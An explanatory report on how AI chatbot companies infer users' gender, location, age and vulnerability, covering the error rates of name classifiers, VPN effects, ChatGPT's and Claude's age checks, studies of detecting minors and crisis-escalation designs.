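The figures for Singapore are rough, since the comparison included countries with as few as 20 runners. NamSor had the surname as well as the first name, which may explain part of its lead. OpenAI uses only first names, so the other two services are closer to its method. Telling the services each runner's nationality helped only a little, lowering Gender API's overall error from 8.7% to 7.5% and hardly changing NamSor's. This fits the conclusion of *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (2022) that existing methods are close to their limit and that more names or cultural context would add little.

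The errors also distort the overall share of women. Without nationality, Gender API classified 12.1% of the women as men but only 4.7% of the men as women, so a field that was half female would appear to be about 46% female. Among Asian runners, the same imbalance lowered the apparent share of women by almost nine percentage points. If OpenAI's lists also misclassify women more often than men, its figures understate women's use.

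*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared the genders that software inferred from names with the self-reported genders of 19,924 authors in sociology, economics and communication. According to Pipal and colleagues' summary, the tools misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and even the best one misgendered 43% of Chinese women.

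A strict confidence threshold reduces wrong labels but leaves more people unclassified. When Sebo and colleagues accepted only NamSor's predictions with at least 90% confidence, its misclassification rate fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about 21% of the runners were not assigned a gender. OpenAI's 95% threshold has the same effect, so its main problem is likely to be missing people rather than wrong labels.

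Many labels can still be wrong when a chatbot's users differ from the people on the list. Suppose 95% of people with a certain name are women in a population with equal numbers of men and women, so the odds that someone with that name is a woman are 19 to 1. If four-fifths of the chatbot's users are men, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's first weeks, the odds for a user with that name fall to 19 to 4, a probability of about 83%. This assumes that men and women with the name adopt the chatbot at the same rates as other men and women.

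Language models, like a strict threshold, leave most ambiguous names unclassified. Pipal and colleagues prompted three models for the gender of each of the 10,000 Chinese names. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned "Unknown" for 91.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71.6%, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, gave no usable label for 92.4%. Haiku's labels matched the majority gender 85.1% of the time, against 70.4% for genderize.io, but Haiku had mostly labelled easy names, and the two did equally well on the 735 names that both classified. More capable models may recognise more names, but the ceiling of 79.7% would apply to them too.

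### Transgender and nonbinary users

A name lookup works for transgender people only if the name on the account fits their gender. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* lists transition among the reasons people change their names. The lookup will probably classify a trans woman as a woman if her account has her new name, but as a man if it still has her old one. The analyst can't tell whether the name on the account is the old or new one.

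The method can't classify nonbinary people correctly. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer scientists, notes that name tools return only two genders. Pipal and colleagues report that, in Lockhart and colleagues' survey, every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. Signals counts a nonbinary user named Maria as feminine and leaves out one named Robin. OpenAI specifies that its categories describe names, not self-identified gender, but news reports often change "typically feminine names" to "women".

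### Bounds for the unclassified names

The possible error from dropping names can be calculated. Let *c* be the share of users whose names the analyst can classify, *f* the feminine share of those names, and *u* the unknown share of women among everyone else. If every classified name is right, the true share of women is

true share = *cf* + (1 − *c*)*u*

Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies between *cf* and *cf* + (1 − *c*). If OpenAI could classify 60% of names and 52% of those were feminine, the lower bound would be 0.6 × 0.52, or about 31%. The upper bound would add the 40% that are unclassified, for about 71%.

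The distance between the bounds equals the share of unclassified users, so surveying more users doesn't narrow it. For a country that only just qualifies for OpenAI's comparison, with 51% of names classified and 60% of those feminine, the bounds are 31% and 80%. If OpenAI published the classified share for each country, readers could calculate the bounds themselves.

The extremes are unlikely, since they require the unclassified users to be all men or all women. But 52% is so close to half that even a modest difference between classified and unclassified users could mean that women are not a majority. With 60% of names classified, women are a majority only if they make up more than 47% of the unclassified users. To establish a majority without any assumption about those users, OpenAI would have to classify more than 96% of names.

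The evidence that the gender gap narrowed is much better than the evidence that women now outnumber men. If OpenAI could classify 60% of names at both dates, the rise from 37% to 52% among those users added nine points to women's share of all users. To cancel this, women's share of the unclassified users would have had to fall by 22.5 points in eighteen months. That seems unlikely, although the mix of users did change. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

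Dropping names does not bias the estimate if men's and women's names are dropped at the same rate. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) explains that a fixed threshold may drop groups at different rates, because more names pass in a group whose names are more distinctive. For example, if half of a country's users are women, and 80% of women's names and 60% of men's names pass the threshold, the published share of women would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%.

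Pipal and colleagues found a severe case of this when they had Claude Haiku infer race from the names of 19,998 voters in North Carolina. A quarter of the sample was Black, but among the voters Haiku labelled, it classified only 9.7% as Black. This was mainly because it gave no label to 75% of Black voters, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters.

*The gender gap in science* used a simple check for such bias. Its 95% rule removed 3.7 million authors and kept 35.5 million. In the name database, the removed names belonged to women 47% of the time on average, and the study concluded that removing them hadn't biased its results. This is only partly reassuring, because the men and women in the database may not have the same mix of names as the scientists. But the rule removed so few authors that the bounds are only about nine points apart, so the bias couldn't have been very large.

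People missing from a count may also be overlooked when someone acts on it. Wang and colleagues had 1,443 people in China, South Korea, Italy and Germany choose scholars to feature in an advertisement. They told some participants what share of their first choices were women, then let everyone choose one more scholar. The feedback raised the share who chose a Western woman from 7.8% to 21.4%, but had no clear effect on the share who chose an Eastern woman, even among Chinese and South Korean participants. A company that relied on feminine names to judge whether its chatbot was reaching women could similarly overlook women in much of Asia.

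### Location from internet addresses

Geolocation services keep databases that match blocks of internet addresses to places, using sources such as registration records and information from internet providers. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the result as an approximate location attached to each incoming request. The location is therefore tied to the request, not the person. Maria's messages from home count towards Brazil, but if she turns on a VPN with a server in the United States, her next messages count towards the United States.

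OpenAI gives no error rate for these locations, but the rate almost certainly varies between countries. People use VPNs more where a government or company blocks services, and VPN companies put many of their servers in a few well-connected countries. Signals excludes countries where OpenAI doesn't operate, but someone in one of them who connects through a VPN may still count as a user in the server's country.

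VPNs distort message counts most in small countries with many VPN servers. Suppose that people in a large country send 100 million messages and people in a small one send 5 million. If 2% of the large country's messages pass through VPN servers in the small one, the large country's count falls by 2% and the small country's rises by 40%.

Mobile networks cause a different error because a phone's data enters the wider internet at one of the operator's gateways, which may be in another city. This can place a user in the wrong US state but the right country, so OpenAI's ranking of states is probably less reliable in this respect than its ranking of countries. When a phone roams abroad, the operator often routes its data through the home country, so a Brazilian on holiday in Japan may still appear to be in Brazil. This helps a study of where users live, but a chatbot that used the address to choose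 a crisis helpline would give the tourist a Brazilian number.

OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person, using World Bank population figures. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the Dominican Republic rose from 53rd to 44th in one quarter, Japan from 43rd to 35th and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th. A change in VPN use could move a country several places even if its residents used ChatGPT as much as before. Sampling error could also do this if the ranks come from the usual Signals sample of 100,000 messages a month. A country that sends 0.05% of all messages would contribute about 150 to a quarter's sample, and its total would typically be off by about 8% from sampling alone.

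Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, also locates users by internet address and compares countries' use relative to their population, so VPNs can distort its rankings in the same way. Either company could estimate the size of this distortion by comparing the country of each address with the country suggested by the conversation. For example, if a large share of the messages from Dutch addresses were in Portuguese and about prices in reais, VPN traffic would be a more likely explanation than Brazilian emigrants.

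## Deciding which accounts belong to minors

A wrong estimate of age can change what a chatbot will discuss with someone or cause them to lose their account, whereas a wrong estimate of gender or country mostly affects published statistics.

OpenAI announced plans for an age prediction system for ChatGPT on 16 September 2025. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. The rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the EU due to follow some weeks later. On 18 August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study features for users aged 13 to 17. It covers everyone who gives an age in that range and everyone the system estimates to be under 18, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

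### How ChatGPT estimates age and corrects mistakes

OpenAI's age system uses the user's stated age, the general topics they discuss, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. OpenAI did not mention topics when it described the signals in January, so it may have added them later, or it may just have left them out of that description. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much weight each signal has.

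Account age is mainly useful as evidence that someone is an adult, since a new account provides almost no information about its owner. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and requires users to be at least 13, so anyone who opened an account in its first weeks and followed the rule is now at least 17.

Topics and hours of use are more ambiguous. Maria discusses algebra in the evenings, as a pupil might, but a mathematics teacher preparing lessons after work would discuss the same topics at the same hours. Both signals depend on the school timetable, so a system that counted them as independent evidence would be too confident that the teacher was a minor.

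The system can override the adult birth date that Maria typed. OpenAI also updates its predictions, so her account could move to ChatGPT for Teens after months in the adult version. She would keep the account and receive an email and a prompt to verify her age. ChatGPT would limit graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and it would stop showing her advertisements. The account can move back if ChatGPT later determines that she is an adult.

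Adults whom the system moved by mistake can verify their age through Persona, an outside identity company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If the user submits a document, Persona checks the birth date and compares the photo with the selfie. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age prediction.

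A selfie on its own gives only another estimate of age. A face may be better evidence than a pattern of use, but it can't establish whether someone is 17 or 18. Young adults who look young may therefore need an identity document, and those without one could remain in the teen version.

Not every user can verify their age this way. OpenAI lets people verify at any time if an updated prediction moved them out of the adult version, but other users have to check whether their settings offer the option. In late November 2026, a fault in the mobile apps showed the option even to people who couldn't use it. Users can object by email to the use of their data for age prediction, but verifying is the only way OpenAI describes to stop the predictions. Users who don't want a company studying their habits therefore have to show a third party their face or passport instead.

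The appeal route also corrects only one kind of error, because wrongly restricted adults have a reason to complain and minors in the adult version usually don't. OpenAI can count the adults who lift the restrictions by verifying their age, which gives it a minimum for the number of adults it has wrongly flagged, but appeals give it no similar count of the minors it has missed. If OpenAI refined the model mainly on successful appeals, the model would flag fewer people, even if it was already missing too many minors.

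### What is known about ChatGPT's accuracy

OpenAI gives no error rate in either announcement or on its help page. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that one unknown was how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the number in the reply Engadget relays, but said that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. The figure is therefore unconfirmed and, because it describes an earlier version, can't be taken as the current error rate.

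Even if the 12% miss rate were confirmed, readers would still need the false positive rate to judge the system, because a system that flagged everyone would miss no minors. They would also need to know which minors it misses. Those who state their true age enter the teen version without any prediction, so the system matters most for those who lie. Suppose a third of minors give an adult birth date and the system misses 12% of all minors. If every miss came from that third, the system would miss 36% of the minors who lie about their age.

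The same problem affects precision. Engadget puts the number of teenagers who use ChatGPT each week at around 100 million, and OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users. Suppose there are 900 million adults and 100 million teenagers, and a third of the teenagers claim to be adults. A system that detected 90% of those teenagers, with a false positive rate of 5%, would correctly move 30 million teenagers and wrongly move 45 million adults. Only 40% of the accounts it moved would belong to minors. The error rates are invented, but the example shows why the base rate should be the share of minors among people who say they are adults, which is lower than the share among all users.

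In an outside test reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them places. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged that age, sometimes repeating it correctly.

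This is good evidence that the chatbot can use a stated age in its answer without the age system acting on it for at least a week. A rule requiring verification after a plain statement such as "I'm 13" would probably have caught these accounts, although it would need some way to recognise jokes, fiction and quotations.

The test is much weaker evidence about recall. For example, if there were five accounts and the system had an independent 45% chance of catching each one, it would miss all five about one time in twenty. The accounts were also new, and testers working through a list of prompts may not use ChatGPT as a pupil would over a school term. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute takes money from both philanthropy and industry, including makers of some products it evaluates.

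OpenAI has promised to default to the safer version when it has incomplete information. These accounts had almost no history and still started in the adult version, so OpenAI seems to treat a typed adult birth date as enough information at first. It may apply the safer default only once other signals cast doubt on that date.

Age detection also misclassifies some adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were put in the teen version. But complaints alone don't show how often this happens, because they don't include the number of adults the system classified correctly.

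### Services that close the accounts of suspected minors

Anthropic requires all Claude users to be at least 18, so it has no teen version to move people into. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts. In April 2026 it began checking some users' identities through Persona, using a document and a live selfie. SQ Magazine (2026) reported that a revised privacy policy also lets Anthropic ask existing users for proof of age if they show signs of being minors. It does these age checks through another company, Yoti, whose methods include estimating age from a selfie.

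Claude's mobile app also gets age information from app stores. Some US states now require the stores to check users' ages and share the results with developers. If Apple's or Google's store identifies someone as under 18, they may not be able to create or sign in to a Claude account. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* says that the company can't change this information, so users must ask Apple or Google to correct any errors. A person could therefore lose access because of a birth date they entered in an app store years ago, even if nothing in their conversations suggested that they were a minor.

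Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes an appeal form for banned accounts, which people can open only while logged in to the account in question. Anthropic's safeguards team can then investigate. *Help with age verification* (May 2026) is a post by a user who had received a notice that Anthropic had found "signals that your account was used by a child". The selfie check repeatedly failed to determine their age, and the verification link was due to expire after 28 days. They had also filled in the appeal form and were waiting for a reply. The post appeared on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple devices, some of whom may find it hard to position their face for a camera. One post can't establish how often the check fails in this way, but an appeal route that relies on a selfie needs testing with disabled users.

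The notice refers to a child using the account, not owning it. If a parent lets a child use their account, the signals may correctly indicate that a child was typing, but an identity check will still show that the owner is an adult. Anthropic then has to decide whether it is checking the owner or the user. OpenAI stops predicting age after verification, which settles the same question in favour of the owner.

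The same false positive rate would be a more serious problem for Claude than for ChatGPT, because Anthropic closes accounts while OpenAI restricts them. Anthropic therefore has a reason to wait for stronger evidence before it acts, but a minor it misses remains on a service with no protections designed for teenagers.

Social media companies make similar decisions on a larger scale. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts of people under 16 in Australia. This count doesn't measure accuracy, since a less accurate system could easily block more accounts. To judge accuracy, a reader would need to know how many of the blocked users were 16 or over and how many children under 16 still had accounts.

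### Detecting minors in Chinese dialogues

Many services that use a chatbot have no account history or birth date for their users. Zhang and colleagues designed their system for these services, where the only evidence is a single multi-turn conversation. Their benchmark contains 8,328 synthetic dialogues in Chinese. About half are requests for emotional support, which a language model wrote from anonymised posts on a help-seeking site. The rest are about learning and draw on the topics of 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or examinations.

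The adult dialogues are deliberately difficult. They include young adults with problems similar to teenagers' and people studying for university or professional exams, so a program that flags anyone who mentions an exam would do badly. Speakers state their age or stage of life in the training and validation dialogues, but in the 1,665 test dialogues the system has to infer it from less direct clues.

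In the simplest method, the researchers gave a small Gemini model the dialogue and asked it whether the speaker was a minor. In the structured method, the same model had to collect and sort evidence first. The researchers also trained a Chinese text classifier and a safety model called Aegis-Guard on the training dialogues. The last column below can be calculated from the other two because the test had almost equal numbers of minors and adults.

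| Method | Recall | Precision | Adults wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, direct prompt | 0.88 | 0.83 | 18% |
| Gemini, structured method | 0.90 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Trained Chinese text classifier | 0.64 | 0.67 | 31% |
| Trained Aegis-Guard | 0.53 | 0.90 | 6% |
| Trained Aegis-Guard, structured method | 0.73 | 0.85 | 12% |

The structured method found only slightly more minors than the direct prompt, but it wrongly flagged about a third as many adults. This difference in false flags matters more when minors are rare. If minors were in a tenth of dialogues, precision would fall to about 62% for the structured method and about 35% for the direct prompt.

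The poor results of the trained classifiers are less informative because they were trained on dialogues in which people stated their age, then tested on data in which nobody did. A company with reliable ages for some of its users could train a classifier on those users' ordinary conversations and might get much better results.

#### Whose clue is it?

The structured method counts only clues about the current speaker. If Maria writes "I have a maths test tomorrow", that counts towards her age, but if her mother writes "my daughter has a maths test tomorrow", that doesn't count towards the mother's age. The chatbot's own speculation about the user doesn't count either.

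The model then ranks the clues by strength. A school assignment that the speaker has to do is strong evidence that the speaker is a minor, and a stable adult responsibility is strong evidence against it. Emotional language, family conflict and writing style are weak evidence, and count only if several of them fit the same account of the speaker's life and nothing stronger contradicts it. For each clue it treats as direct evidence, the model has to give a short exact or near-exact quotation that a reviewer can find in the dialogue. A developer could check exact quotations with a text search, which would catch some invented evidence.

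The system also retrieves up to three similar dialogues from the training set. The model may use these only to check consistency, not as a source of facts about the current speaker. When Zhang and colleagues removed these dialogues and the information about timing and scenario, recall rose slightly to 0.92, but the share of adults wrongly flagged more than doubled to about 14%. When they removed the requirement for traceable quotations, the model wrongly flagged slightly fewer adults but found only 86% of minors, probably because searching for quotations helps the model detect weak clues spread over several turns.

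The researchers automated improvements to the instructions by having another language model, DeepSeek-V3, examine the errors on the validation dialogues and propose changes. The program kept a change only if it helped without making specified measures worse, and it rejected 14 of 25 proposals. The accepted changes reduced the share of adults wrongly flagged from about 10% to 6%. Most of the improvement over the direct prompt therefore came from the researchers' original structure.

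#### Whether to infer age at all

The system estimates someone's age only when the request concerns the age, school stage or risk of a particular speaker, or when several weak signs support the same conclusion. A question about how schools teach algebra doesn't justify profiling the person who asks it, and neither does a single school-related word, an emotional remark or a mention of a child.

Zhang and colleagues tested this decision separately on 480 requests, half of which called for an age estimate. They used 288 requests to improve the description of when to estimate age, then tested it on the remaining 192. The revised description raised recall from 72% to 86%, while precision fell by less than one percentage point.

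The system misses a minor if either stage does. If the first stage sends 86% of the cases that need an age estimate to the second, and the second recognises 90% of the minors among them, the whole system finds about 78%. This is a rough calculation because it assumes that the errors are independent and the two tests used different material. A company that reported only the 90% would overstate how many minors it protects. ChatGPT instead seems to estimate age for accounts generally until their owners verify their age, which avoids first-stage misses but profiles many more adults.

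#### Human readers and synthetic minors

Fifty adults aged 20 to 30 also judged 40 of the test dialogues, mostly difficult ones, and were right 72.6% of the time on average. Their accuracy was 83.4% on the ten easy dialogues but only 54.8%, little better than chance, on the five that Zhang and colleagues classed as boundary cases. Two dialogues split the readers exactly in half. The 72.6% can't be fairly compared with the structured method's 92% accuracy on the full test, because the readers judged a harder set.

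When 50 people can't agree on a boundary case, the text may not contain the answer. In the learning dialogues, a program assigned the label based on the school stage or type of examination behind the topic, so a model that gets the label right has shown it can recover what the designers put in. A real 17-year-old taking a university course, or an adult returning to finish school, might not fit this scheme. Real teenagers may also show fewer typical signs of their age in their writing than teenagers simulated by a language model.

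Zhang and colleagues advise against basing high-stakes automated actions on their system's output alone, and want human review and a way to appeal in uncertain cases. Their caution seems right, since we can't tell from the benchmark how the system would perform on a real service or in another language.

### A 17-year-old who writes formally

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used a very small sample of real writing. Three students at an American community college, a male aged 17, a woman aged 28 and a man aged 45, had answered the extra-credit question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The 17-year-old described happiness as a concept with many interpretations and ended "I am unsure if I am happy". The 45-year-old joked about wanting season tickets for ice hockey.

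Lee gave all three answers to six language models and asked them to match each answer to one of the three ages and genders. Random matching would assign the 17-year-old's answer to an adult two-thirds of the time. In another version, the models estimated ages without being given options, and an estimate counted as correct if it was within three years of the true age or was a range that included it.

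| Model | 17-year-old's answer matched to an adult | Mean stated confidence, all answers | 17-year-old's age estimated correctly without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 88% | 0% |

The weaker models mostly attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman. According to Lee, they took formal, cautious prose as a sign of maturity. Similarly, Zaman and Garimella found that Llama assigned younger ages to older users who used informal language or modern software. But teenagers have good reason to write formally for a teacher or when asking a chatbot to check an essay.

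The results without options look worse than the matching results, but they don't directly measure whether a model can detect minors. When the writer is 17, an estimate of 20 counts as correct because it is within three years, though it would leave him in an adult product, while an estimate of 13 counts as wrong, though it would correctly identify him as a minor. For a decision at 18, it would be more useful to know how often the estimates fell below 18.

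Small changes to the prompt had large effects on some models. When Lee truthfully said that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy across the three answers fell from 94% to 69%. The word "college" may have made a 17-year-old seem less likely, although Lee didn't test this. A reminder that writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but made no detectable difference to the three weakest models. Anyone who builds an age classifier from a prompt should test the exact wording they will use, including any description of the service.

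Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, it was higher on average when the model was wrong. Claude Fable 5 was the only model whose confidence rose with accuracy, and the relationship was weak. A company that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers could miss many of the errors. Stated confidence worked better for Zhang and colleagues, whose structured method produced scores that ranked minors above adults with an average precision of 0.96 out of 1. The difference may come from the evidence in the dialogues or from the structured method, so developers need to check the scores on their own users.

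The models' explanations were no more reliable. After Lee revealed the true ages, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. It was also the least accurate and most confident model in the basic test.

Lee ran 1,081 sessions, but all of them used the same three texts. The repetitions show that a model reads a particular text consistently, but not how often it would misjudge teenagers in general. Lee chose the texts because they go against the stereotype, and says explicitly that the study doesn't estimate a general error rate. The study also didn't compare the results with human judgments, so people might have found the task just as hard.

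The ground truth also can't be rechecked. The students recorded their own ages at the time, but the signed originals were later lost. They wrote the answers for a class, before the idea for the study arose, and Lee has no documents showing that they consented to research. Lee is now seeking consent and will remove the text of anyone who declines.

The structured method would probably give the 17-year-old the same wrong label as the stereotype does. Its rules treat style as weak evidence, so it would have little reason to call him an adult for writing formally. But his answer contains no school assignment, parental rule or other clue that he is a minor, so the system would probably mark the evidence as insufficient and return "not a minor". Better reasoning can't recover an age that the text doesn't reveal, so how he is treated depends on the default the system uses when evidence is lacking.

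### What the law asks of age inference

Under European, British and German rules, services are increasingly expected to know whether a user is a minor, but the rules don't specify how accurate an inference has to be. As Lueks and colleagues describe them, none sets a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. It lists age assurance as one way very large platforms and search engines can reduce risks. The Act doesn't require platforms to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor. A chatbot that only holds private conversations may not count as an online platform, so a company must first establish whether these duties apply.

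The European Commission's guidelines on the act give five criteria for judging a method. Accuracy is how precisely it determines whether a user is above or below an age limit. Reliability is whether it works consistently in real conditions, not only in a laboratory. Robustness is how well it resists attempts to get around it, especially by minors. Non-intrusiveness means a company may process only the age-related information it strictly needs and must choose the least intrusive of equally effective methods. Non-discrimination means the method must not disadvantage or exclude groups, for example because of disability, language or ethnic origin.

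Age inference meets some of these criteria better than others. Zhang and colleagues' results come from a laboratory, so they provide evidence about accuracy but hardly any about reliability. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test suggests that typing an adult birth date can be enough to get around ChatGPT's system for at least a week. Using more of a person's history may improve accuracy, but it makes the method more intrusive. A company can't claim to have chosen the least intrusive of several equally effective methods until it has measured how effective they are.

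The act also prohibits advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. An age prediction could provide that knowledge. The phrase doesn't specify a probability, so a company would have to decide whether a well-calibrated score of 70% is enough or whether it needs 95%.

Britain is stricter about pornography. Under the Online Safety Act, services that publish or allow it must use "highly effective" checks to keep people under 18 from normally encountering it. The acceptable options that Lueks and colleagues list include digital identity services, credit cards, facial age estimation and checks by mobile networks, but not inference from behaviour. Persona's selfie and document checks fit that list better than ChatGPT's age prediction. Other services that children are likely to use must assess the risks and take proportionate measures.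 A separate British code on children's data lets such services either treat every user as a child or find a reliable way to tell children from adults.

Germany has the most demanding rule for the most harmful material, such as hardcore pornography. Providers must reliably identify each user and authenticate them every time they return, which prevents a child from using an adult's verified account. For content suitable from age 16, a check that the user's age is plausible can be enough. German law also requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where feasible and reasonable, which may conflict with methods that need an account.

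Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media took effect on 10 December 2025. A system that only separates people under 18 from adults can't enforce it, because it puts 15-year-olds and 17-year-olds in the same group. Changing the age threshold requires new tests, since a classifier may recognise 12-year-olds well and still confuse 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds.

The US state laws behind Claude's app-store restriction instead require the store to establish the user's age and pass it to the developer. This can give the developer better evidence than a conversation would. But Maria could avoid a check in Claude's mobile app by using a browser, and those states' laws wouldn't cover her in Brazil.

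European data protection law creates a circular problem for age checks. When a digital service relies on consent to process personal data, it needs a parent's consent for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. Lueks and colleagues point out that an age-checking service is usually such a service itself. It would have to know a user's age before it could tell whether it needed a parent's consent to check it.

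## Detecting users who may be in danger

A company might treat a user as vulnerable for several reasons. The user may be in crisis now, for example writing about self-harm, or may have a lasting condition such as depression. They may rely emotionally on the chatbot, or belong to a group with a higher average risk, such as teenagers or people who have recently lost a partner. A system that detects one of these kinds of vulnerability may be useless for detecting the others.

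### Which kinds of vulnerability show in text

A current crisis is the kind of danger most likely to show in a user's messages, because people in crisis sometimes write that they want to die or have a suicide plan. Many don't, but a classifier may detect those who do.

People with a lasting mental health condition often write nothing that clearly reveals it. Someone with depression may ask how to sleep better or apologise for a missed deadline, but so may someone without it. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry, points out that many people who rely on chatbots for mental health support have no diagnosis or have never had treatment. They may not describe themselves as ill, even when asked. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with a Stanford laboratory. The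 chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people.

Emotional reliance develops over weeks or months. OpenAI looks for signs that a user is attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A single message such as "talking to you really helps" could come from a user who is reliant or from one who isn't. Hours of use don't show whether a user is reliant either. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) cites research that separates frequent use from problematic use by its consequences, such as loss of control or giving up valued activities. A chatbot company can't tell whether a user has stopped seeing friends unless the user mentions it.

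Namvarpour and colleagues analysed quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, most of them probably by teenagers. The writers described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence and trouble at school. They felt guilt or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. They had noticed something about their own use and described it to other people, so their posts are probably much clearer than anything they typed to the chatbot.

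A company has to infer whether a user belongs to a group by the methods described in earlier sections, with the same errors. Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to find posts by teenagers, and in a check on 1,000 posts it had a precision of 95% but a recall of only 74%. Even when a company correctly identifies a user as a teenager, it learns little about whether that user is currently in danger, because most teenagers aren't in danger and many people in danger are adults.

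### From a flagged message to a human response

The usual design has several stages, each covering fewer people in more detail. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a process of this kind for adults. A user can nominate another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to complete in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way.

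Parental alerts began in September 2025 with a similar design. *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025) reports that an automated system flags possible danger and sends the exchange to specially trained staff.

The first stage can go wrong if it considers only one message. "I can't do this any more" might be about algebra homework or suicide, and the preceding messages may show which. Several messages can also be alarming together even if none is alarming alone. OpenAI therefore looks for what it calls aggregate signs of interest in suicide, as well as explicit statements. It also uses short notes on earlier safety-relevant context to connect such signs across separate conversations.

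Some responses to a flag don't need a human reviewer. ChatGPT can display a helpline, suggest a break or transfer a sensitive conversation to a model that handles such subjects more safely. If the flag is wrong, the user sees an unnecessary phone number. A mistaken message to a parent or friend can do more harm, so there is good reason to have a person review the flag first.

Anthropic's process for Claude is shorter, because its classifier triggers the helpline banner directly. The banner lists services for the user's region from ThroughLine, a company whose network covers more than 170 countries. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm includes people seeking advice about someone else in distress and people working with fiction that centres on suicide. When concerns reach Anthropic from outside, such as through reports by other users, it follows a separate procedure and assesses how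 specific and imminent the risk is.

The classifier therefore detects moments when a helpline might be useful, a much broader category than moments when a user is in danger. It works as Anthropic intended when it triggers the banner for a novelist writing about a suicidal character. But the share of conversations that trigger the banner would greatly overstate how many Claude users are in crisis, and the flags would be a poor basis for contacting anyone's family.

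The percentages Anthropic published with its description of the classifier in December 2025 measure the quality of Claude's replies, not the classifier's recall or precision. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. It refused 0.075% of harmless requests on the same subject. A model could reply well to every message in the test even if the banner failed to appear.

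The last stage depends on services outside the company. Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, reports that chatbots are referring more young people to an Irish messaging service, and that they arrive in greater distress. Staff need longer to calm them, and contact the emergency services when they can't. This is evidence that some referrals reach people who need them, but it doesn't show how many others ignored the helpline or never saw it.

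### OpenAI's estimates of how many users are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of users showing each of three kinds of possible distress. The last column of the table applies those shares to the more than 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), assuming the shares had not changed by then.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
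|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Between 1.35 million and 3.33 million users a week show at least one kind of sign. The February update mentions new tests with long simulated conversations but gives no new figures for the share of users affected.

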